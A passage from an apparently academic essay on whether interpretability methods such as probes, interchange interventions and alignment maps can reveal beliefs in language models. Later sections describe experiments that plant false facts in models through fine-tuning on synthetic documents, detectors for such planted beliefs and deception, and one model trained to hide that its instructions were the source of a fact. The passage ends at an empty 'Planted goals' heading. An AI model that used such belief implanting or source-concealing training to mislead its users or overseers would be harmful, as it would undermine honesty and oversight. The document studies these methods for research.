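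In the earlier example, a model has a pattern in layer 12 and another in layer 20 that both rise with reports of rain. If an investigator lowers the layer 12 pattern during a report of rain and the model stops recommending an umbrella, the pattern helps to cause the recommendation. If the model still recommends an umbrella, the result is harder to interpret. The pattern may play no part in the recommendation, or the model may also keep the same information elsewhere.

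Behavioural tests can only vary the input, and a different weather report may change thousands of internal states at once. An intervention can change one state without changing the states around it, so it directly tests the inner part of a role specification, including what the model would do if it had a certain belief and its desires stayed the same.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Jacqueline Harding's "Operationalizing representation in natural language processing" (2023) proposes three conditions that a pattern of activations must meet to represent something. "How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation" (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) summarizes them. In the weather model, the *information* condition requires the pattern to carry information about whether it is raining. The *use* condition requires the model to use that information in its task. The *misrepresentation*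 condition requires that the pattern can be wrong, for example by indicating rain on a dry day.

Probes test for information and interventions test for use. These are conditions on representing, which is less than believing.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close counterparts of the first two conditions but rejects the third. Harding included the third so that representation could explain a system's successes and misrepresentation could explain its failures. The paper replies that neither explains anything on its own, so tests for representation need not include misrepresentation. That may be right about representation in general, but a belief must be something that can be false.

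The third condition is also difficult to establish. Suppose the weather model treats reports of drizzle as reports of sun. We would like to say that its rain state is wrong in those cases, but we could also say that the state represents "rain other than drizzle" and is never wrong. The second description fits the network better because it also predicts the model's answers about drizzle. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate description of a network to a more accurate one. They suggest that the preferred description might be simpler, or that the larger system might treat the drizzle answers as errors and tend to correct them.

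### Swapping states between inputs

If lowering a pattern changes the answer, the pattern has some effect, but it may not have the effects that a belief about rain should have. *Causal abstraction* is a stricter method that compares a network with a proposed algorithm step by step. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the method with the example of a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two and then add the third. We can't tell from the network's answers whether it does the same, because the total doesn't depend on the order.

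An investigator who thinks that certain activations carry the sum of the first two numbers can test this by running the network on (4, 5, 7), which gives 16, and recording those activations. The investigator then runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replaces the same activations with the recorded ones. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. If the activations carry the sum of the first two numbers, the replacement changes that sum from 3 to 9, and the network adds 3 and outputs 12. If they carry the sum of the last two numbers, the replacement changes that sum from 5 to 12, and the network adds 1 and outputs 13.

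| What the swapped activations carry | Output with (4, 5, 7) as the other input | Output with (4, 6, 9) as the other input |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 13 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 13 | 16 |
| Sum of the first and third numbers | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 16 | 19 |

One pair of inputs may not be enough, since two hypotheses can both predict 13 for (4, 5, 7). Researchers try many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this test to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, the paper compares five possibilities: the model has added nothing yet, has added one of the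 three pairs, or has added everything. It combines algorithms because a single one may be only partly faithful to the network.

Such tests can detect differences that behaviour doesn't reveal. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes two inputs, each true or false, and answers correctly in all four cases. The proposed algorithm gives the same answers, so behaviour alone can't rule it out. It has two internal variables, and the value of each can be swapped between 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differed from the algorithm's in 6 of them, so the two agreed in 81.25% of swaps.

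The test requires an alignment map, the rule that says which activations count as which variable. The simplest kind assigns each variable its own neurons, much as Chalmers required each component to have its own region. Trained networks rarely fit such a map. Suppose s is the sum of the first two numbers, z is the third, and the adding network has two activations, h₁ = s + 3z and h₂ = s − z, whose average is its output. The activations are 12 and 0 for (1, 2, 3), and 30 and 2 for (4, 5, 7). If we change s in the first input from 3 to 9, its value in the second, and leave z at 3, the algorithm predicts an output of 12. Replacing h₁ with its value from the second input gives 15, and replacing h₂ gives 7, so neither neuron carries s. But (h₁ + 3h₂)/4 always equals s, and (h₁ − h₂)/4 always equals z. If we make the change to s using these combinations and convert back to activations, we get 18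 and 6, and the network outputs 12, as predicted.

This map is linear, because it only multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds the results. It is also reversible, so we can convert the changed variables back into activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, a method that trains a linear map of this kind to make the swaps succeed. One test case was a network that takes two pairs of objects and computes whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that no assignment of whole neurons fitted this algorithm, but that rotating the activations in one layer revealed it.

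The same technique could in principle distinguish the two explanations of the chatbot that agrees with its user's mistake about history. We could run the model on a neutral question about the event, then on the same question with the user's claim attached, and copy the state that realizes its belief about the event from the first run into the second. If the user's claim had changed the model's belief, the copied state should restore the answer from the neutral run. If the model only wanted to please the user, its belief was the same in both runs, so copying the state should make no difference.

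However, swaps would not help us choose between Anna's two sets of credences and utilities. If a network calculated expected utilities, both sets would predict the same output after every swap of its credence state, because the higher odds of rain and the rescaled utilities would still cancel out.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

The experiment with the chatbot assumes that we have found the state for its belief. If we may use any reversible map to find it, we can apparently make the experiment come out either way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this for neural networks in general, under five assumptions:

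1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer would lead to that output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Given these assumptions, for any algorithm that performs the task, some alignment map lets the network pass every interchange test. The tests use only values that some input could produce, including values that result from earlier swaps, as in the recursive interchange interventions defined in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

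The second assumption gives every layer something like Chalmers's input memory. Since the activations in a layer identify the input, a map can relabel them with whatever values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, the labels come from two different inputs, and the map has to turn the combination back into activations. By the third assumption, some activations lead to the answer the algorithm predicts, and we can build the map to produce those. For the adding network, one map turns the swapped labels into activations that produce 12, and another turns them into activations that produce 13. The same network therefore adds the first two numbers first on one map and the last two first on the other.

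The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers if activations have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory when a model has a large vocabulary, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their words.

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so they also trained flexible non-linear maps. One test used short texts in which one person gives something to another, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out which of two orders the names come in, then uses that order to pick a name. They tried to match this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

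Interchange accuracy was 100% for untrained models with random weights. The two smallest models could also be aligned after training, although they never learned the task. The largest model began to learn it around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map that Sutter and colleagues tracked during its training was nearly perfect from the start. A network with random weights has no method for finding the recipient of a mango, so the map must have supplied the method. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that performs the task.

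In practice, the non-linear maps didn't match every algorithm. On the task with two pairs of objects, they matched two algorithms almost perfectly in every layer of a trained network. For a third algorithm, which copies the first object and then does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument about the rock, and their example shows how such a map can work. A circuit compares the first pair of objects and separately computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. Nothing in the circuit uses the result of the first comparison. We can still define "the second pair matches" as "the first comparison agrees with the final answer", which is always correct. Under this definition, the circuit implements the algorithm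 that compares each pair and then compares the results. But to "set" the first comparison, we have to replace the circuit's rule for computing the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair.

They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets an investigator control what the circuit does. But they deny that every such implementation explains a system's success. The minimal sense is too weak for belief, because if we have to rebuild a chatbot's later layers to "change its belief", we learn more about how we can alter the chatbot than about what it believed.

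### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues found a similar problem without using complicated maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that not both are, or it could check whether only the first is true or only the second is. An internal state that means "at least one" in the first method has no counterpart in the second.

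The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that passed every interchange test for it. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 alignments, including some for each.

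As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one such interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one such alignment.

But a task with four possible inputs puts few constraints on what can realize it. Lewis expected a theory with more lines to have fewer realizations, and Méloux and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell with each added function up to four, with no clear change after that. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, and nobody knows which difference affects the number of explanations more.

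They also ask whether we need a unique explanation. An engineer may accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network's behaviour. Whether we need a unique one to attribute beliefs depends on how the explanations differ. If all of them contain a state for rain and differ only over which neurons carry it, we could follow Lewis's more cautious suggestion and attribute only what they have in common. If one contains a state for rain and another contains only a state for "the user wants to hear about rain", they share very little that we could attribute.

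### Directions that combine two unrelated parts

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a network that copies its input. It has three hidden activations and a single output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The third activation carries the input to the output. The first also equals x but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *disconnected*. They call the second *dormant*, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

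Now suppose we swap along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The base input is 1, with activations (1, 0, 1), and the other input is 5, with activations (5, 0, 5). The two inputs differ by 4 in the combined direction, all of it from h₁, and the swap divides this difference equally between h₁ and h₂, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃. The direction therefore passes the test for every pair of inputs, although the network normally uses neither h₁ nor h₂ to carry its input. It passes because the swap transfers information from h₁, which is disconnected from the output, to h₂, which is normally dormant but can change the output.

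Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier research suggested that certain attention heads detect which name comes first and pass this information through the residual stream, and that the block of neurons in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that block to carry the order of the names, and another in the residual stream at the same layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed, and how often the swap made the model choose the wrong name. If a swap removed more than 100% of the preference, the model preferred the wrong name on average.

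| What they swapped | Preference removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the block had a much larger effect than swapping the whole block. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence later layers eliminated most of that effect. The researchers concluded that the swap had created a variable rather than found one the model uses.

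The same mechanism may explain some edits like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other researchers had found that such edits can work even on weights that don't seem to store the original fact, and Makelov and colleagues argue that these edits can work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores its beliefs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this way of detecting illusions also rejects good directions. In the copying network, the direction of h₃ is obviously the correct one. But h₂ can cancel out part of it, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. If we remove that part, as Makelov and colleagues did in GPT-2, and swap the value from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, the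 output is 1.8 instead of 5.

Wu and colleagues also think the result for GPT-2 is too weak to count as an illusion. The trained direction in the block made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they call a failure to find anything. They point out that the "preference removed" can be large when the model's behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by noting that several components often contribute to one decision, so three components with an effect of this size would together reverse it.

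Both groups think GPT-2 doesn't use the block to carry the order of the names, and when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment they also got about 4% for the block and 70% for the residual stream. They disagree about what the copying network shows. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that their labels are artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one and turns the other two into a disconnected and dormant pair. The network then resembles the relay machine, whose two circuits were equally good candidates for the belief that it is raining. In GPT-2, however, a similar rotation would have to mix the neurons in the block with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model's design. That is a reason to call the direction in the block gerrymandered, but it comes from how the network is built, and no interchange test provides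 it.

### Choosing which maps to allow

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The best justification is that a layer typically begins by multiplying the activations it receives by weights and adding the results, so it can compute a linear combination of them directly. Information encoded nonlinearly would need further processing before the network could use it. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the related point that, in both brains and machines, information in a convenient format plays no role in producing behaviour unless other parts of the system receive it.

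Restricting the format also helps with Harding's third condition. An unrestricted decoder can correct for every oddity in the activations, as the phrase "rain other than drizzle" does. As *Use and usability* explains, even the best linear decoder may make mistakes, and we could count these as misrepresentations of the world by the system.

Restricting the maps to linear ones mostly prevents close matches with untrained models. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own success at the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear representations, but they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so these maps may be learning part of the task too.

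Some networks use non-linear representations. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a pattern of activations stores which symbol it is and the pattern's size stores its place in the sequence. They knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map, but this could change, and a belief that was harder to decode would still be a belief. Requiring a linear map also doesn't always exclude bad candidates. The misleading direction in the copying network is linear, and the thousands of interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted used only ranges of activation in single neurons.

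Testing maps on new inputs is a more direct remedy. Wu and colleagues criticise the experiments on edited facts for training each direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return a stored answer. The million-item list had the same fault, since it could not be used to predict the next weather report.

The results depend heavily on how new the test inputs are. The maps that scored 100% on untrained models were tested on new examples, but these contained names from the maps' training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the maps failed. Researchers who ran only the first test could easily have concluded that a network with random weights understands who received the mango.

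Geiger and colleagues favour generalization because we almost always want to explain more than the behaviour we have already seen. Suppose a child can compare two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces. If she does this by judging whether the pictures in each pair are the same and then comparing the judgements, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows. If she fails, the state she used for "same" was about faces, or at most about some limited range of things. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that using linear maps to find an algorithm inside a model can help predict how the model will perform on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price falls within a range in a different currency.

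Generalization is also the best of these remedies for belief, since a belief about rain should affect answers to questions that nobody has thought of yet. But it can't exclude the misleading direction in the copying network, which works for every possible input. And "exclusive or" has only four inputs, so an investigator soon runs out of new ones to test.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends comparing explanations of a network by their virtues, as philosophers of science compare theories. It assesses four methods of interpreting networks and finds that they often neglect virtues such as simplicity, unification and general laws. Comparing virtues should help when one explanation needs a separate rule for every topic and another needs a single rule. It is less useful when the rivals have very similar virtues. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss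 a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron, and report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

Interpretationists already use virtues like these to choose among sets of beliefs and desires, so a representationalist who relies on them needs to explain what looking inside the network adds. Part of what this adds is far more data, because an explanation of the network's mechanism has to fit the results of thousands of swaps as well as its ordinary outputs. But if several explanations still fit, people's finding one of them more satisfying is only indirect evidence about how the network works.

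Each of these remedies helps rule out gerrymandered realizers, as philosophers wanted naturalness to do. Lewis thought naturalness was objective and so needed no further justification. Geiger and colleagues hesitate to rely on such a metaphysical notion, because they think we should be able to learn from a causal explanation how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. The restriction to linear maps replaces general resemblance with a narrower criterion, which is whether the rest of the network can easily read the state. This criterion is relative to the system, as a defender of multiple realizability should want. Testing on new inputs checks for a consequence of resemblance, since states that really have something in common should continue to behave alike.

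These two ideas support each other. Geiger and colleagues argue that a map is unlikely to work on new inputs if its variables don't match how the system processes information. If so, linear maps are a good default as long as they generalize better than the alternatives, and researchers should abandon them in any network where they don't. The misleading direction in the copying network remains, but both candidates there always carry the same number, so we would learn nothing more about what the network represents by choosing between them.

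### Plans and other people's beliefs

Some studies have combined interventions with other evidence and reached more convincing results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned without a built-in model of how the game works, and its design didn't require it to plan.

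Bush and colleagues trained probes to find concepts that would be useful for planning, and followed how plans formed in the network's activations. They then changed the activations and confirmed that the plans affected the network's moves. The network's planning method strongly resembled a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal at the same time. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time that the network began to play better when given extra time to compute.

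That last finding doesn't depend on an alignment map. A flexible map can make a network with random weights appear to follow an algorithm, but it can't make the network play better when given more time. A stored table of moves wouldn't improve with more time either. The evidence for plans is therefore much stronger than high interchange accuracy alone would be.

A plan combines information about the world with a goal, so this is closer to evidence about desire than most research on language models. But the network always has the same goal. Its desire to get the boxes onto the marked squares could be a separate state, or could be built into how it forms every plan. To tell which, researchers would need a network that pursues different goals at different times, and would have to change its goal without changing its information about the board.

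Language models also keep track of what characters in a story believe, which *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) investigates. This is not evidence about the model's own beliefs, though it is easily mistaken for it. Suppose Anna leaves her umbrella in the hall, and while she is out her brother moves it to the car. A model that correctly answers that Anna will look in the hall must have some state that represents her false belief. Intervening on that state might change the answer to "the car", so the state could easily meet Harding's conditions. But the state represents that *Anna* thinks the umbrella is in the hall, whereas the model, if it believes anything about the story, should believe that the umbrella is in the car.

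Interventions could help distinguish the two. Changing the state for Anna's belief should change the model's predictions about where she will look, but not its answer when her brother asks where the umbrella is. Changing a state for the model's own belief should change its answer to the brother, but not its prediction about Anna unless she has seen the umbrella being moved. The distinction is harder to draw when the model itself plays the character. If a user asks a model to play a doctor from 1750, the state that makes it recommend bleeding may work much like the state for Anna's belief. The same could be true when the model plays the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be.

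## Tests on models with planted beliefs and goals

A method for finding beliefs needs to be tested on known cases, as a metal detector can be tested on buried coins, but nobody has an independent record of what a language model believes. Researchers usually assume that a capable model believes familiar truths such as "Paris is in France", but a probe that labels such statements as believed may be detecting truth or what textbooks say, not what the model believes.

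Researchers can distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for a model's beliefs by training the model to believe something false. If the training succeeds, the truth probe should reject the false claim and the belief probe should accept it. Other researchers plant a hidden goal in a model and check whether investigators can discover it.

### Planting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible to absurd.

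| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

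For each fact, they prepared several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A bare claim leaves too much open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. The description includes such details so that the model has a consistent story to learn.

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of planting facts in a model. *Prompting* puts persuasive text before the conversation without changing the model's weights. Another model wrote 20 versions of this text, and the researchers used the most effective. *Mechanistic editing* adjusts particular weights so that, for example, the model treats 450°F instead of 350°F as the right temperature for baking a cake. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* continues the model's training on artificial news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that treat the fact as true. For each fact,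 the researchers used 40,000 such documents, totaling about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Testing how deep the belief goes

The tests cover much of the role specification for belief. The tests of *generality* used tasks that depended on the planted fact without mentioning it. A model that believes bakers use 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven. It should also raise its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. A separate language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

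Prompted models and models trained on documents both used most of the planted facts in this way, though less often when the fact was obviously false. Edited models mostly failed to do so. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, it did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions that required it to apply the fact. A model can evidently learn to repeat a claim without acquiring a state that affects many different answers, the kind of state Block's lookup machine lacked.

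To test *robustness*, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, except when it was obviously false. One of them used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer reasoning made little difference. In an experiment with six facts, a different model, Qwen3-32B, switched between the planted fact and the true one while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

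Robustness is in one respect an odd test of belief, because beliefs should respond to evidence. The opponent in the debate correctly told the model that its training included a falsehood, which is evidence, so a model that gave way might have been reasonable. Slocum and colleagues can answer that they were looking for resemblance to ordinary knowledge, which people don't usually give up after a short argument, and that a model that has read 40,000 documents supporting a claim has some reason to resist. But a high score shows at most that the state is stable, not that it responds to evidence as a belief should.

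The last group of tests measured *internal resemblance* to ordinary knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on everyday statements, then applied them to each planted fact and to the truth it had replaced. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, the probes usually classified the planted fact as true and the original truth as false. This held for both prompted models and models trained on documents, even though prompted models often stopped asserting the planted fact when challenged.

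A stricter test used *adversarial* probes, which are trained to find any direction in the activations that separates planted falsehoods from truths. The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 ordinary facts they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones planted with documents, including all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events before it.

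But a probe can detect a difference without detecting disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a statement seemed. Their artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

Much of the variation in these results came from differences between the facts. On most of the tests, the probability that the model assigned to the false answer before planting predicted about 60% of the variation between facts.

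### One model for any planted fact

Training a new model for every fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that believes whatever fact appears between special markers in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact between the markers before each document. They tested it on facts it had never seen in training.

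The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without citing its instructions as the source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably raised the scores after training. When a user pushed back, the model kept to the fact less often than models trained on documents about only that fact.

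Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they would tend to make the model produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model answered. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact between the markers. In the newly trained model, they were about as rare as for true facts.

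That is useful evidence that the model wasn't privately rejecting the fact. But the words also became less prominent for false statements outside the markers, though they didn't disappear. Training may therefore have made the model somewhat less sceptical in general, as well as making it accept the marked facts.

A further stage of training shows why a purely behavioural measure can mislead. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never naming its instructions as the source. The belief rate rose on several tests, but the reward was almost the same as the measure. They point out that the model could have learned to stop mentioning its instructions without believing the fact any more firmly. For facts about the model's own situation, such as whether someone is testing it, they had only behavioural evidence, and they don't claim that the model believed those facts.

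### Whether planting gives a known answer

A researcher who trains a model on false documents knows what the documents contain, but not whether the model believed them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that planting beliefs therefore doesn't remove the original problem. To find out whether the planting worked, researchers have to use the same methods they would use to find out what any other model believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* also treats measurement as the core problem, and suggests that language models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" instead of crisp beliefs.

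This objection applies to any single test, but it is weaker against a group of tests that could have disagreed. The methods Slocum and colleagues used to plant facts did well on some tests and badly on others, and plausible facts did better than absurd ones. A planted fact that passes every test is a better standard for judging a new method of attributing beliefs than an assumption about what models believe, even if passing doesn't make it certain that the model believes the fact.

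Planted facts may also differ from ordinary ones in ways that make them too easy to find. Slocum and colleagues planted the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous approval. Without precautions, training on documents that assert a planted fact can make a model bring it up where it doesn't belong. When asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model suggested a character whose sister had died of ALS and who was moved by the Relyvrio results. Asking models whether they had any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted fact. The difference between a model's activations before and after training also contained information about the fact, even on unrelated web pages.

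Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced these effects, as did teaching the model to associate the documents with a special opening marker. But a method that finds planted beliefs might still rely on traces that natural beliefs don't leave. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) isolates planted behaviours by keeping only the dominant direction of the difference between a model's weights before and after training. That method couldn't find a model's belief that Paris is in France, which the model probably acquired gradually from thousands of pages along with everything else it learned.

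Smith and colleagues also raise a difficulty with the evidence from behaviour. If a man says that the ice on a lake is safe and then walks the long way round, his walk is better evidence of his belief than his words are. But when a chatbot calls the ice safe and later recommends the long way round, both are text, and it isn't obvious which to treat as the action. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents that write and run code may be better subjects, since they have more opportunities to do something that contradicts what they say.

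Instructions can also change what a model believes, or merely get it to play a role. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that Gemini's belief about its own identity had probably changed. When prompts gave Gemini a more theatrical role, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. The false statements in the two cases look alike, and the researchers had to change the context to tell them apart.

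### Believing and accepting

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, by the philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede, uses this need for different contexts to object to probes. The objection relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1992 distinction between believing a claim and *accepting* it. People accept a claim when they treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence but doubt it at home.

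Beliefs respond to evidence and stay roughly the same across contexts, while acceptance can vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that a state of acceptance in a language model could be coherent, uniform and influential enough to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief. They doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to distinguish acceptance from belief, and they note that designing suitable training examples would be a research project in itself.

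Suppose a model is planning an outdoor concert. The only forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, and hiring a marquee costs £500. If the musicians play plastic recorders worth £200 in total, the model doesn't hire the marquee. If they play violins worth £100,000, it hires the marquee, tells the audience to bring coats and moves the drinks indoors. The evidence about the weather is the same in both cases, and only the stakes differ.

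The model's credence in rain may still be 0.1 for both the recorders and the violins. If rain would ruin the instruments, the expected damage is £20 for the recorders and £10,000 for the violins, so hiring the marquee makes sense only for the violins. The model may also have accepted that it will rain, which means planning as though rain were certain without raising its credence. Or its credence may have risen for the violins, which would be a mistake, because the price of a violin isn't evidence about the weather.

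It can help to add a side question in which the user asks whether to take a free raffle ticket that pays £10 if it rains or one that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads. A model with a credence of 0.1 in rain should recommend the coin ticket in both versions, even if it has accepted that it will rain for the purpose of planning the concert. If it recommends the rain ticket only when there are violins to protect, something it treats as information about the weather is changing with the stakes. As a check, we can keep the recorders and change the forecast to a 90% chance of rain. A model that forms beliefs from evidence should then switch to the rain ticket.

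Slocum and colleagues ran experiments that come close to testing this distinction. A model told to pretend that a false fact was true did well on ordinary questions about it, but poorly when also asked to scrutinise its reasoning. They also trained a model on conversations whose instructions stated that the facts were false and that it must pretend otherwise. When they removed those instructions, the model no longer asserted the facts. By contrast, training on documents planted plausible facts almost as well when each document began with a notice that its contents were false. These comparisons support Friedman and Duede, since the pretence became visible only when the context changed.

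The same may be true of ordinary prompting. Standard probes indicated that prompted models took the planted fact to be true, but the models often gave it up when challenged. They may have believed it and changed their minds, or only accepted it for the sake of the conversation. The challenges can't distinguish these possibilities because they added arguments and information. A test that raised the stakes without adding evidence would distinguish them better.

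### What internal evidence can add

Friedman and Duede want researchers to start by studying models' behaviour in many settings, varying the instructions, the user's requests, the available tools and the length of the conversation. They cite Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models read or talked more about an issue, their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede think findings like this can help people decide when to trust a model, whether or not it has beliefs.

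That seems right for many practical purposes. But they accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and there are always more contexts than anyone can test. A model could give the right answers about the concert and the raffle by using a separate rule for each kind of question, and those rules might give inconsistent answers in the next case.

The best reply to Friedman and Duede's objection is that internal evidence can show whether one state drives the behaviour in all the contexts. In the concert example, researchers could look for a state whose strength changes the choice of raffle ticket, then make the same intervention while the model plans the concert. If weakening that state also makes the model less inclined to hire a marquee, for recorders and violins alike, a single estimate of the weather probably drives all these decisions. If they instead find a state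 that affects only the plan for the violins and has no effect on the raffle, that state looks like acceptance. A probe that only reads activations could not establish this, so the objection is much stronger against probing than against intervention.

The reply also concedes to them that the intervention is informative only because someone has thought of contexts in which belief and acceptance lead to different choices. Friedman and Duede give a similar example from neuroscience. Some fish locate objects with weak electric fields, and researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

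In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, behavioural tests and probes each revealed differences that the other missed. Prompted models and models trained on documents behaved differently when challenged, although standard probes gave similar results for both. Subtle falsehoods planted with documents mostly survived the challenges, but adversarial probes could still distinguish them from ordinary knowledge. The adversarial tests used a smaller model, so the comparison isn't exact. Agreement between behavioural and probe evidence is therefore more informative than either alone, especially if training has targeted one of them, as in Sutradhar and Roger's last experiment.

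### Planted goals

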